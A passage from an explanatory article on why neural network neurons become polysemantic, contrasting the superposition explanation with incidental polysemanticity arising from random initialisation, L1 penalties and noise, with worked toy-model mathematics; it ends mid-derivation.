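# Incidental polysemanticity: why neurons respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons

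## Polysemantic neurons and the usual explanation for them

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a nonlinear function to it, and outputs the result, called its activation. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout in an image, or the fact that a text is in French. People who want to understand how a trained network works would like neurons and features to match one to one, because the list of active neurons would then show what the network has detected.

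Some neurons come close to this, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. A neuron that responds to only one feature is *monosemantic*. Many others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated features. OpenAI Microscope, a public catalogue of neurons in vision models, includes neurons that fire on clusters of images as unrelated as poetry and dice. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in large language models seldom match a clean feature. Neuroscientists observe the same phenomenon in brains, where a neuron may respond to several task variables or to combinations of them, and call it *mixed selectivity*.

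In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a neuron as polysemantic only if two kinds of input both activate it strongly and changing its activation changes the network's behaviour with respect to both concepts. They also allow for concepts that have no natural human description, so a neuron that appears to respond to unrelated things may be responding to a single concept nobody has named.

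The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this account "widely accepted". The alternative is *incidental polysemanticity*, which arises from chance and the dynamics of training in a network with at least as many neurons as features. The shortage of neurons still accounts for a good deal of what the usual explanation is meant to cover.

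### A network with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues built an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) small enough to understand completely. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each of which is one feature, so the features are known in advance. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden layer of $m$ neurons, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then produces an approximation of the original list from that layer.

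Let $W$ be a table of weights with one row per feature and one column per neuron. Row $W_i$ is the *encoding* of feature $i$: the $m$ weights by which the network writes that feature into the hidden layer. The hidden layer holds $W^T x$, the sum of all the encodings, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The network then reads the features back with the same weights (hence a "tied" autoencoder):

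$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W W^T x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with each feature weighted by its importance.

Leaving the bias aside, the value that the network reads back for feature $i$ is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(|W_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j\Big)$$

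The first term is the signal. The sum after it is *interference*, the error in reading one feature that comes from other features with overlapping encodings. If all the encodings are at right angles, every product $W_i \cdot W_j$ is zero and there is no interference. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, so a network that represents more than $m$ features must have some overlap.

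Interference between features can be worth accepting only if the model has a ReLU. Without the ReLU the model is linear, and Elhage and colleagues show that representing a feature lowers the loss but overlap between features raises it, always by enough that representing more than $m$ features never helps. The linear model therefore represents only the $m$ most important features. With the ReLU, some interference does no harm. If an active feature pushes the readout of an inactive feature below zero, the ReLU sets that readout to zero, which is the right answer. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Interference causes errors mainly when several features are active at once, which happens less often when features are sparser.

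Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a network with two hidden neurons on five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, the network gave each of the two most important features its own direction and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their encodings arranged in a pentagon.

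The number of exactly perpendicular directions grows only linearly with $m$, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially. A wide layer could therefore, in principle, hold far more features than it has neurons, with only a little interference between each pair.

### Two features on one neuron

The smallest case has two features and a single neuron. Feature 1 has weight $+1$ and feature 2 has weight $-1$, so the neuron's value is $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network reconstructs feature 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and feature 2 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

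| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Neuron $h$ | Read back | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | yes |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | yes |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | no: both vanish |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | no: both read too low |

The sign of the neuron's value shows which feature is present, and its size shows how strongly. This works whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active they cancel, and no decoder can fully recover the features, because $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ give the neuron the same value.

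Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put error rates on this example. Let each feature be either 0 or 1, and active with probability $p$, independently of the other. The shared neuron goes wrong only when both are active, which has probability $p^2$, and it then misreads both, for a total expected squared error of $2p^2$. A neuron reserved for feature 1, with feature 2 always read as zero, has an expected error of $p$. Sharing therefore wins whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$ the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, a tenfold difference. (The comparison is a little generous to sharing. The reserved neuron could at least guess the average value of the feature it has dropped, which brings its error down to $p(1-p)$ and moves the break-even point to one third.)

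The ReLU matters here as much as the sparsity. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best *linear* readout of either feature from this neuron explains half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU readout, the share explained approaches 100% as $p$ shrinks. Someone who tested the neuron with a linear probe might therefore conclude that it represents the features badly, even though the network can recover them almost perfectly.

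The two weights also need opposite signs. With weights $+1$ and $+1$, the neuron holds $x_1 + x_2$, and the network outputs the same number for both features. When only feature 1 is active, the network reports both as active, so it now fails on the most common informative inputs, those with one active feature. Training can still end up near such a solution when the features are dense. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment alongside the 2022 paper, for the model without a bias. In this calculation, if both features are important and often active, the two weights can settle near $1/\sqrt{2}$ each, and the network outputs the average of the two features for both.

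Elhage and colleagues trained this two-feature network over a grid of sparsities and relative importances to see which solution it learned. The network either ignored the second feature, dedicated the neuron to it, or stored it opposite the first, and the boundaries between these outcomes were abrupt.

### Which features get a dimension of their own

With more neurons there are many ways to share, and it helps to have a measure of how much of the layer each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the *capacity* of feature $i$ as

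$$C_i = \frac{|W_i|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. It works as a fraction of a dimension. A feature whose encoding is perpendicular to all the others has $C_i = 1$. In the two-feature example the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1 + 1$, so each feature has half a dimension. A feature with no encoding has zero. The capacities in a layer never add up to more than $m$, so capacity is a budget, and one can ask how a network that minimises its loss would spend it.

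The answer has the logic of any budget: spend on each feature until the next bit of capacity is worth the same everywhere. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs and whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The expected loss is

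$$(k-1)\sum_i \big(|W_i|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

Here $k$ is the *kurtosis* of the features, the average of $x_i^4$, which measures how heavy-tailed their distribution is. The first sum penalises getting the weight of a feature wrong and the second penalises interference, so a large $k$ reduces the relative penalty for interference.

The best allocation depends on a threshold $\lambda$, set so that the capacities add up to $m$. Features with importance above $\lambda$ get a whole dimension, features with importance below $2\lambda/(k-1)$ get nothing, and features in between share dimensions. A normal distribution has $k = 3$ (researchers often quote *excess kurtosis*, $k - 3$, which is zero for a normal distribution), and at that value the two cutoffs are equal. When $k$ is 3 or less, no dimensions are shared, and the $m$ most important features get one each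 while the rest get none.

Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are spread evenly around zero, then $k = 1.8/p$. A feature active 60% of the time has $k = 3$, exactly the limit. One active 10% of the time has $k = 18$, and features this sparse will share dimensions if their importance is between about 12% and 100% of the threshold. The theory therefore predicts that the most important features should have their own dimensions, those of middling importance should share, and the least important should not be represented. The range of importance in which features share should widen as features get rarer.

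The same shortage of neurons can produce neurons that mix two features or neurons that mix dozens, depending on the network. In the ReLU autoencoder, Elhage and colleagues found that features tend to stay at half a dimension each over a wide range of sparsities, because pairing features in opposite directions works so well. In the squaring network, a feature's capacity varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and the features that share capacity form one large group, each spread over many neurons.

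### Polysemanticity and superposition

These toy networks exhibit *superposition*, which means they represent more features than they have dimensions, using overlapping directions from which each feature can still be recovered. According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks do this too, and this is why their neurons are polysemantic. Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, but it is a hypothesized cause of the polysemanticity observed in neurons.

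Shi and colleagues adopt a definition, which they credit to Prieto and colleagues, that keeps them apart. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- *Overlap*: the encoding of each feature in the set has a nonzero product with the encoding of at least one other.
- *Recovery*: a single stated decoder reads every feature in the set back to within a stated tolerance.

Neither condition involves individual neurons, so neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, suppose two features are encoded on two neurons as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both encodings by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each neuron now responds to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the encodings are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers the original encodings.

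The recovery condition is there because any carelessly chosen set of directions will overlap, and an overlapping set is a useful code only if the feature values can be recovered. The two-feature example shows that recovery can depend on the decoder. The pair passes with a ReLU but fails with a linear readout if the tolerance is stricter than half the variance. Shi and colleagues also point out that a set of $m$ or fewer features can satisfy both conditions. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions therefore requires a count of the recoverable features, which a list of neurons with several labels each does not provide.

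We might expect features to line up with neurons because many layers have a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture, a penalty, noise or the optimiser treats differently from other directions. The standard example is a layer that applies an activation function to each neuron separately. In a layer without a privileged basis, the neuron axes are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with them.

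The hidden layer of the 2022 autoencoder has no privileged basis. The ReLU acts on the output, and the hidden neurons affect that output only through $W W^T$, which stays the same if all the encodings are rotated together. With more than one hidden neuron, the model therefore determines how the encodings are arranged relative to one another, but not which neuron represents what. It models superposition directly, and accounts for polysemantic neurons only through the further argument that $n$ directions cannot all lie along $m$ axes.

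A larger reservation is that the toy model assumes the shortage. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists the model's premises as sparse concepts, concepts of varying importance, and many more concepts than neurons. The experiments show convincingly that training produces superposition under those premises, but they cannot show that the premises hold in a given layer of a given network. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The web edition of *Toy Models of Superposition* makes a stronger claim, presenting the theory as an explanation of why neurons are sometimes monosemantic and sometimes polysemantic. Barez and colleagues are more cautious and say that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition.

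### When there are enough neurons

Suppose there are at least as many neurons as features, so $m \geq n$. For encodings of length one, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of $n(n-m)/m$ on the total squared overlap in a layer. For five features on two neurons the limit is 7.5, which the pentagon meets exactly. At $m = n$ the limit is zero, so the features no longer have to overlap. The autoencoder can give each feature its own neuron with weight 1, which makes $W W^T$ the identity and the reconstruction perfect. The capacity account leads to the same conclusion, since there is enough capacity for every feature to have a whole dimension. This leaves open why a neuron would still carry several features.

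Elhage and colleagues provisionally defined a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also assumes that polysemanticity disappears once there are enough neurons, which is the claim in question. This problem does not arise in toy models, where a feature is an input coordinate, whatever the network does with it.

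The gap between the best solution and the one that training reaches is a better place to look for an explanation. The capacity theory describes only the best solution. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent, the usual training method, has trouble moving from one arrangement of encodings to another even in their tiny networks. For some experiments, they trained each network several times and kept the best run. This makes sense for studying the best solution, but the discarded runs also produced trained networks, and someone who trains a large model usually gets only one run.

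Sparsity makes it easier for features to get stuck sharing a neuron. In the earlier example, two features that are each active 5% of the time share one neuron. If there were an idle neuron next to it, moving one feature there would remove all the error. But the error is only 0.005, and it comes entirely from the one input in 400 on which both features are active. The pressure to separate them is therefore weak, and a modest force in the other direction could outweigh it. Shi and colleagues cite one such case, a toy model in which random initial weights put several features on the same neuron and a penalty on activity then keeps them there.

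Neurons may become polysemantic for several reasons even when there are enough of them. Features may overlap by chance in the initial weights, and a sparsity penalty may then make the overlap permanent. Noise and dropout during training could also be causes, as could initial weights that training never reorganises. The activation function and optimiser may matter too, because they determine which axes, if any, the features line up with. For some tasks or data, a neuron that mixes features may be more useful than one that doesn't.

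## Chance overlaps at the start, fixed by a sparsity penalty

In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) built a small autoencoder that has at least one neuron for every feature but still ends up with two features on some neurons. They attribute this to the random weights a network has before training, which by chance make one neuron respond to a given feature slightly more strongly than the others do. Training amplifies the difference. If training also favours having few active neurons, that neuron can end up carrying the whole feature, which is called a *winner-take-all dynamic*. If the same neuron happens to start with the strongest response to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up carrying both. A later version of the paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds noise in the neurons as another cause.

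### An autoencoder with enough neurons

The model is a variant of the tied ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with $m \geq n$ and no biases. Every training input contains exactly one feature at full strength, so it is *one-hot*, meaning that one coordinate is 1 and all the others are 0. The hidden layer is linear, so its neurons can take negative values. Training adds an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values.

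When only feature $i$ is active, the hidden activations are simply the encoding $W_i$, so the penalty is $\lambda |W_i|_1$, where $|W_i|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $W_i$ (its L1 norm). The output for feature $i$ is $|W_i|^2$, which should be 1. The output for any other feature $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$, which should be 0. Adding up the squared errors and penalties over all $n$ inputs gives the loss:

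$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1-|W_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda |W_i|_1\Big]$$

The reconstruction is perfect if every encoding has length 1 and no two encodings have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron meets both conditions, and so does pairing the features, with feature 1 at $+1$ and feature 2 at $-1$ on the first neuron, features 3 and 4 on the second, and so on. The dot product within each pair is $-1$, which the output ReLU turns into zero. Any mixture of single and paired features also works.

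The total penalty is $\lambda n$ whether or not features share neurons, because each encoding has a single weight of size 1 in all of these arrangements. The arrangements therefore still have equal loss, and the outcome depends on the initial weights and the path training takes from them.

### How one weight wins

The initial weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. This makes the length of each encoding roughly constant however wide the layer is. Each encoding then changes during training according to

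$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = (1-|W_i|^2)\,W_i \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)\,W_j \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(W_i)$$

where $t$ is training time. (The exact gradient has a factor of 4 in front of the first two terms. Lecomte and colleagues drop it, which amounts to rescaling $\lambda$ and $t$.)

The three terms act like forces on an encoding. The feature benefit lengthens it until its length is 1. Interference pushes it away from other encodings that point in a similar direction. The L1 penalty moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, whatever its size.

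Without interference, each encoding evolves on its own. The feature benefit pushes the weight $W_{ik}$ on neuron $k$ up in proportion to its size, and the penalty pushes it down by a constant amount. The weight grows only if the first push is stronger than the second, which gives a threshold:

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-|W_i|^2}, \qquad \frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = (1-|W_i|^2)\,\big(|W_{ik}| - \theta\big)$$

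Weights above $\theta$ grow and weights below it shrink, so the gaps between weights widen. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ has to be below roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, the typical size of an initial weight, or it would drive all the weights to zero at the start.

For example, if an encoding has three weights, $W_i = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$, and $\lambda = 0.06$, its squared length is $0.49 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.83$, so $\theta = 0.06/0.17$, or about 0.35. The first two weights grow at rates of $0.059$ and $0.025$, while the third shrinks at a rate of $0.009$.

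The second weight grows only briefly. As the encoding gets longer, $1 - |W_i|^2$ falls and the threshold $\theta$ rises. In a numerical solution, the threshold catches up with the second weight at about 0.51 after one unit of time, and the second weight then starts to shrink too. The third weight reaches zero after about 7 units and the second after about 18. The remaining weight settles near 0.97, slightly below 1 because of the penalty.

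### How long it takes

Lecomte and colleagues used the L1 norm to work out how quickly the number of nonzero weights in an encoding falls from its initial value of $m$. If an encoding of length 1 has $N$ nonzero weights of similar size, each has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the L1 norm is about $\sqrt{N}$.

The length of the encoding changes slowly compared with the individual weights, so the feature benefit and the penalty must nearly cancel in their effect on it. This gives

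$$1-|W_i|^2 \approx \frac{\lambda\,|W_i|_1}{|W_i|^2}$$

Substituting this into the equation for the individual weights and adding up over the $N$ nonzero ones gives

$$\frac{d|W_i|_1}{dt} \approx \lambda\left(\frac{|W_i|_1^2}{|W_i|^2} - N\right)$$

If all the weights had the same size, the bracket would be zero and the L1 norm would not change. Random weights have different sizes, which makes the bracket negative. As long as the remaining nonzero weights keep a reasonable spread of sizes, the bracket is proportional to $-|W_i|_1^2$. A quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its own square falls as one over time, so the L1 norm is of order $1/(\lambda t)$.

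This decline begins at about $t = 1/(\lambda\sqrt{m})$. Until then, the L1 norm stays near its initial value, which is of order $\sqrt{m}$. The decline ends at about $t = 1/\lambda$, when a single weight remains. Lecomte and colleagues simulated this with interference switched off, using $m = 100{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.00001$. If we set the unknown constants to 1, an encoding of this size would keep most of its weights until about $t = 300$, have about 100 left at $t = 10{,}000$, and have one left at $t = 100{,}000$. A weaker penalty slows the process but still leaves a single weight. In the three-weight example, $1/\lambda$ is about 17, close to the 18 time units that the second weight took to disappear.

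### When two features pick the same neuron

Interference matters little at first. The dot product of two random encodings has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{m}$ and is as often negative as positive. The total interference on one encoding from all the other features is of order $n/m$, while the feature benefit is of order 1. This argument is loose when $m = n$, because both forces are then of order 1. The positive dot products also shrink exponentially, because the two encodings push each other apart.

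Later in training, each encoding has only a few weights left. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ still share one neuron $k$, their dot product is $W_{ik}W_{jk}$, and what happens next depends on the signs of these two weights.

If the two weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the output ReLU turns it into zero. The overlap then causes no error and puts no force on the weights, so both features can stay on the neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call this a *benign* collision. If the signs are equal, the collision is *malign*, because each feature activates the other's output and the resulting error pushes both weights to shrink. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.5, for example, their product is 0.35, so interference pushes the first down at a rate of $0.35 \times 0.5 = 0.175$ and the second at $0.35 \times 0.7 = 0.245$. The smaller weight falls faster. One of the weights, or sometimes both, soon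 drops to zero, and a feature that loses its weight on this neuron has to rely on another neuron where it still has one.

A polysemantic neuron results when the *largest* weights of two features collide benignly. By symmetry, the largest weight of feature $j$ is on the same neuron as that of feature $i$ with probability $1/m$, and their signs are opposite half the time. The probability for each pair is therefore $1/(2m)$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

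$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

This unproven estimate assumes that the weight that starts largest usually ends up largest, but a malign collision can change which weight does. Lecomte and colleagues proved results about the feature benefit and the penalty together, but not about all three forces together. *Incidental polysemanticity* lists as an open problem how likely a feature's largest weight is to stay the largest throughout training.

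### Counting the shared neurons

To check the estimate, Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with $n = 256$ features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. At the end of training all the weights were zero or close to $1$ or $-1$, so it was clear which features each neuron carried. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to $1/m$, as predicted, and the constant of one quarter was fairly accurate too. For a range of widths, the formula gives:

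| Neurons $m$ | Neurons per feature | Expected shared neurons | Share of all neurons | Share of features affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 512 | 2 | 32 | 6% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 1 | 0.006% | 0.8% |

With 256 neurons, the formula implies that 64 neurons carry two features, 128 carry one, and 64 carry none.

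The formula works well even at $m = n$, where collisions are common and must push many features off their first neuron. A different count, which is not in the post, suggests why. Each neuron has two places for a feature, one positive and one negative, and malign collisions ensure that each place holds at most one. If $n$ features end up in random places of the $2m$ available, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is $n(n-1)/(2(2m-1))$, which is again 64 when $n = m = 256$. Features that lose a collision therefore don't spoil the estimate, provided that they move to roughly random places.

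The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when $m$ exceeds about $n^2/4$, which is about 16,000 neurons for 256 features and 250 billion for a million. Lecomte and colleagues conclude that adding neurons is a much less realistic solution here than when polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons, where $m = n$ is enough. They suggest that splitting a shared neuron and training a little longer might work better.

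However, a layer with no shared neurons is a demanding target. The share of features affected is $n/(2m)$, which is inversely proportional to the layer's width, so ten neurons per feature would leave only 5% of features sharing. Someone could therefore interpret most of such a layer without quadratic width, but could not rely on this average to be sure about one particular neuron.

### What the penalty contributes

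Researchers usually add L1 penalties to make neurons less polysemantic, so it would be odd if the penalty caused polysemanticity, as this result seems to suggest. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found the usual effect in its toy networks, where solutions were more polysemantic when the L1 penalty on the activations was too weak. Too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task.

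The two results are compatible because they compare the penalised network with different things. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* asked why the model needed the penalty at all. Benign collisions don't increase the loss even without it, so the commenter expected every neuron in an unpenalised network to be highly polysemantic. The authors agreed that every neuron would then have nonzero weights for every feature, but said that without the penalty the hidden layer, like that of the 2022 autoencoder, has no privileged basis, so it would make more sense to look at the angles between encodings than at individual neurons. The L1 penalty depends on the axes, so adding it makes what a single neuron represents a well-defined question.

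At $m = n$, every neuron mixes all the features without the penalty, whereas with it a quarter of the neurons mix two features each. The penalty does not achieve the ideal of one feature per neuron because it removes small weights regardless of which other features the neuron represents. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) similarly argues that an L1 penalty in sparse autoencoders pushes neurons to activate rarely but does not directly penalise them for responding to several features.

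The penalty also makes the sharing permanent. Once it has set a weight to exactly zero, a small push cannot make the weight nonzero again, because the penalty pushes back with constant strength $\lambda$. A feature whose other weights are all zero therefore cannot easily move from a shared neuron to another one.

### Features that occur together

The same commenter's more serious objection was that no input in the training data contains two features, so a benign collision doesn't hurt performance. If each feature were active independently with reasonable probability, as in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, some inputs would contain both features of a pair, and their signals would cancel. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would then go down "very significantly", probably to zero if the features were frequent enough and training went on long enough.

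The authors replied that the assumption is fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together, and that they expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time. They agreed that someone should test this by varying how often features co-occur.

A short calculation that neither side made shows when each would be right. Suppose two features are each active independently with probability $p$ and share a neuron with weights $+1$ and $-1$. As in the earlier two-feature example, the expected squared error is $2p^2$, and each feature loses a fraction $p$ of its signal on average.

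Now suppose there is a free neuron. Moving the second feature entirely to that neuron would remove the error and, for $\lambda < 1$, lower the total loss. But gradient descent has to move it in small steps. Let the first step turn the second encoding slightly, from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2},\, \varepsilon)$, where the second coordinate is the weight on the free neuron.

- *The gain.* On inputs with both features, each output rises from 0 to only about $\varepsilon^2/2$. The squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon^2$ on those inputs, or $2p^2\varepsilon^2$ on average.
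- *The cost.* Whenever the second feature is active, the hidden layer has about $\varepsilon$ more activity than before. The penalty therefore goes up by about $\lambda p \varepsilon$ on average.

The gain depends on $\varepsilon^2$ and the cost on $\varepsilon$, so for a small enough step the cost is always larger, however often the features co-occur. Every small move towards the free neuron therefore increases the loss, and training gets stuck in the shared arrangement even though it isn't the best solution.

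The trap's depth depends on how $p$ compares with $\lambda$. When $p$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the gain exceeds the added penalty once $\varepsilon$ passes about $\lambda/(2p)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $p = 0.1$, that is a weight of only 0.05, which random fluctuations in ordinary training might produce. With the same $\lambda$ and $p = 0.001$, the encoding would have to move almost completely to the free neuron before the loss dropped below its starting value.

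When two features start to collide during training, each probably still has smaller weights on other neurons. By the same calculation, such a weight grows if it is larger than about $\lambda/(4p)$ and otherwise keeps shrinking. This also favours separation when $p$ is well above $\lambda$ and sharing when $p$ is well below $\lambda$.

The commenter's claim probably holds for features that are common relative to the strength of the penalty, and the paper's claim for rare ones. The shortage explanation also relies on rare features, so this restriction doesn't count against the incidental explanation in particular. But the calculation covers only two features on a layer with no others active, and a trained network would have many active at once. It also applies only to this model. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) finds that frequent co-occurrence of features produces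 polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders.

### Negative activations

A more restrictive condition is that the shared neuron must be able to take negative values, because the output layer uses the sign to distinguish the two features. If the hidden neuron had its own ReLU, it would output zero whenever only the feature with the negative weight was active, and that feature would be lost. Two features could then share the neuron only if their weights had the same sign, which is a malign collision that training breaks up.

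This excludes many of the neurons that researchers most want to interpret. The hidden neurons of image classifiers typically use ReLU, and many language models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU whose output never falls below about $-0.17$. Neither function's output can go far enough below zero to store a second feature the way the model does.

Lecomte and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that a collision could also be benign if the two features never occur in the same context, because the rest of the network could use the context to tell them apart. For example, a neuron might respond both to a feature of French prose and to a feature of computer code, while other neurons indicate which kind of text the network is reading. This would work with a ReLU. It also seems closer to what people find in real networks, where neurons fire positively for several unrelated things. But the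 post only points to a possible toy model of this case, and both the count of $n^2/(4m)$ and the experiment that supports it concern sharing by sign.

Another limit is that L1 regularisation, as *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges, is not very common and is not the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. The authors chose it because it makes the winner-take-all dynamic easy to analyse, and they suggest looking for the same dynamic with nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations).

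L1 penalties on activations are common in *sparse autoencoders*, though. A sparse autoencoder is a wide network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units, called latents. It is meant to separate features that the original neurons mix, so latents that mixed features by accident would defeat its purpose. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) describes the L1 penalty as a standard way to train such a network, alongside methods that keep only the $K$ largest activations or use a ReLU with a jump in it. The paper also notes that the L1 penalty makes the learned activations systematically too small, the same effect that left the weight in the earlier example at 0.97.

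The model applies directly to few of the networks that people study, because it needs both a sparsity penalty and activations that can go negative. Sparse autoencoders have the penalty, but they usually apply a ReLU or a similar function that keeps their latents from going negative. The linear layers of a language model can have negative activations, but they normally have no such penalty.

### How wide a sparse autoencoder must be

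Chen and colleagues also ask how many latents a sparse autoencoder needs for each feature to get its own. Some of their arguments involve a width of order $n^2$, but these resemble the result of Lecomte and colleagues less than they appear to, and so offer little independent support for it.

In their setting, the input to the autoencoder is a sum of a few feature directions, and there may be more features than input dimensions. Each latent starts with a random direction. To learn a feature, a latent should begin well aligned with it and poorly aligned with the others. Their proof randomly divides the $m$ latents into $n$ groups, one for each feature, and picks the latent in each group that is best aligned with its feature. The alignments behave like draws from a standard normal distribution, and the largest of $k$ such draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. Each group has $m/n$ latents, so the chosen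 latent's alignment is about $\sqrt{2\ln(m/n)}$.

A width of $n^2$ makes it nearly certain that every feature has a well-aligned latent, but it doesn't guarantee that the latent is more closely aligned with that feature than with any other. To guarantee this, Chen and colleagues bound the chosen latents' alignments with the other features by about $\sqrt{4\ln n}$. A chosen latent's alignment with its own feature exceeds this bound only if $m/n$ is greater than $n^2$, so the width $m$ has to be well above $n^3$.

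Their main theorem, which covers training as well as the start, has a different requirement again. The necessary width is

$$m \gtrsim n \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{b^2}{2h_i^2}\right)$$

where $b$ is the negative bias of the latents and $h_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ typically appears in the inputs that contain it. A more negative bias or a weaker feature calls for a wider network. If every input contains three equally strong features, then $h_i^2 = 1/3$, and the range of biases that the theorem allows implies a width somewhere between $n^3$ and $n^4$.

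The theorem also assumes that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, that no two features occur together too often (the fraction must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$), and that the bias stays fixed. The autoencoder has no L1 penalty, since the bias keeps the latents sparse. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that each latent's contribution to the output is vanishingly small, so each latent learns independently of the others.

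This last assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it is also the main reason the required width is so large. In simulations without it, Chen and colleagues needed no more than about three latents per feature, for example 1,024 latents for 384 features. Once a latent has learned a feature, its output removes that feature from the remaining error. Other latents then receive no signal to learn the same feature, so those that would have become duplicates can learn something else.

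The features in Lecomte and colleagues' model interact from the start, but their experiment still produced close to $n^2/(4m)$ shared neurons. The interaction doesn't remove the sharing because a benign collision on one-hot inputs leaves no error for training to correct.

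## Noise and dropout during training

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports, from theory and experiments, that random noise in the neurons can confine features to single neurons and produce incidental polysemanticity, as an L1 penalty can. In both cases, chance puts several features on the same neuron and training strengthens the overlap.

Other researchers also think noise causes polysemanticity, but for the opposite reason. They argue that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes a network spread each feature over many neurons, so each neuron ends up carrying several features.

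These claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of noise. A measure of how concentrated an encoding is helps to compare them:

$$\rho_j = \frac{\sum_k W_{jk}^4}{|W_j|^4}$$

$\rho_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ has all its weight on one neuron, and $1/r$ if it has equal weights on $r$ neurons. Some kinds of noise make the loss lower when $\rho_j$ is large, while dropout makes it lower when $\rho_j$ is small.

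### Noise that favours single neurons

Suppose we add independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each hidden neuron $k$. The readout of feature $j$ sums these noise terms, each multiplied by the weight $W_{jk}$. The variance of the sum is $\sigma^2|W_j|^2$, which depends on the length of the encoding but not on its direction. Noise can therefore favour the neuron axes only through a property other than its variance.

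The tails of the noise do depend on direction. Let $\kappa$ be the excess kurtosis of the noise on each neuron. Excess kurtosis multiplied by the squared variance gives a quantity called the fourth cumulant, and for independent variables fourth cumulants add up, just as variances do. Multiplying a variable by $W_{jk}$ multiplies its fourth cumulant by $W_{jk}^4$. The noise that reaches output $j$ therefore has excess kurtosis

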